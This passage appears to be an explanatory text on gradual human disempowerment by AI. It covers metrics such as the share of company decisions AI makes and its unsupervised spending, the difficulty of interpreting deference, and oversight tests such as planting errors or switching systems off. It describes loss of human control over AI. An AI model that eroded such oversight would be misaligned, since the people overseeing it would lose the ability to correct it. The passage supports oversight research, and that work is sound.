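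Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Regular measurements would help because people may not notice a series of small losses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for armed forces, but adds that researchers first need a clear formal definition of gradual disempowerment.

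Some obvious measures of disempowerment are hard to interpret. A board that overrules its software less often each year may simply have better software. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, does not treat deference as disempowering in itself. It also says people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete directly against autonomous systems. The early stages of disempowerment could therefore be hard to see, because humans would still hold the posts.

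A company could test whether its reviewers still exercise judgement by occasionally planting a serious error in the software's advice. Reviewers who approve the error probably control the decision in name only. The company could also switch the system off for a week to see whether staff can still do the work. If they can, the people in charge could take back the decisions they delegated to it.
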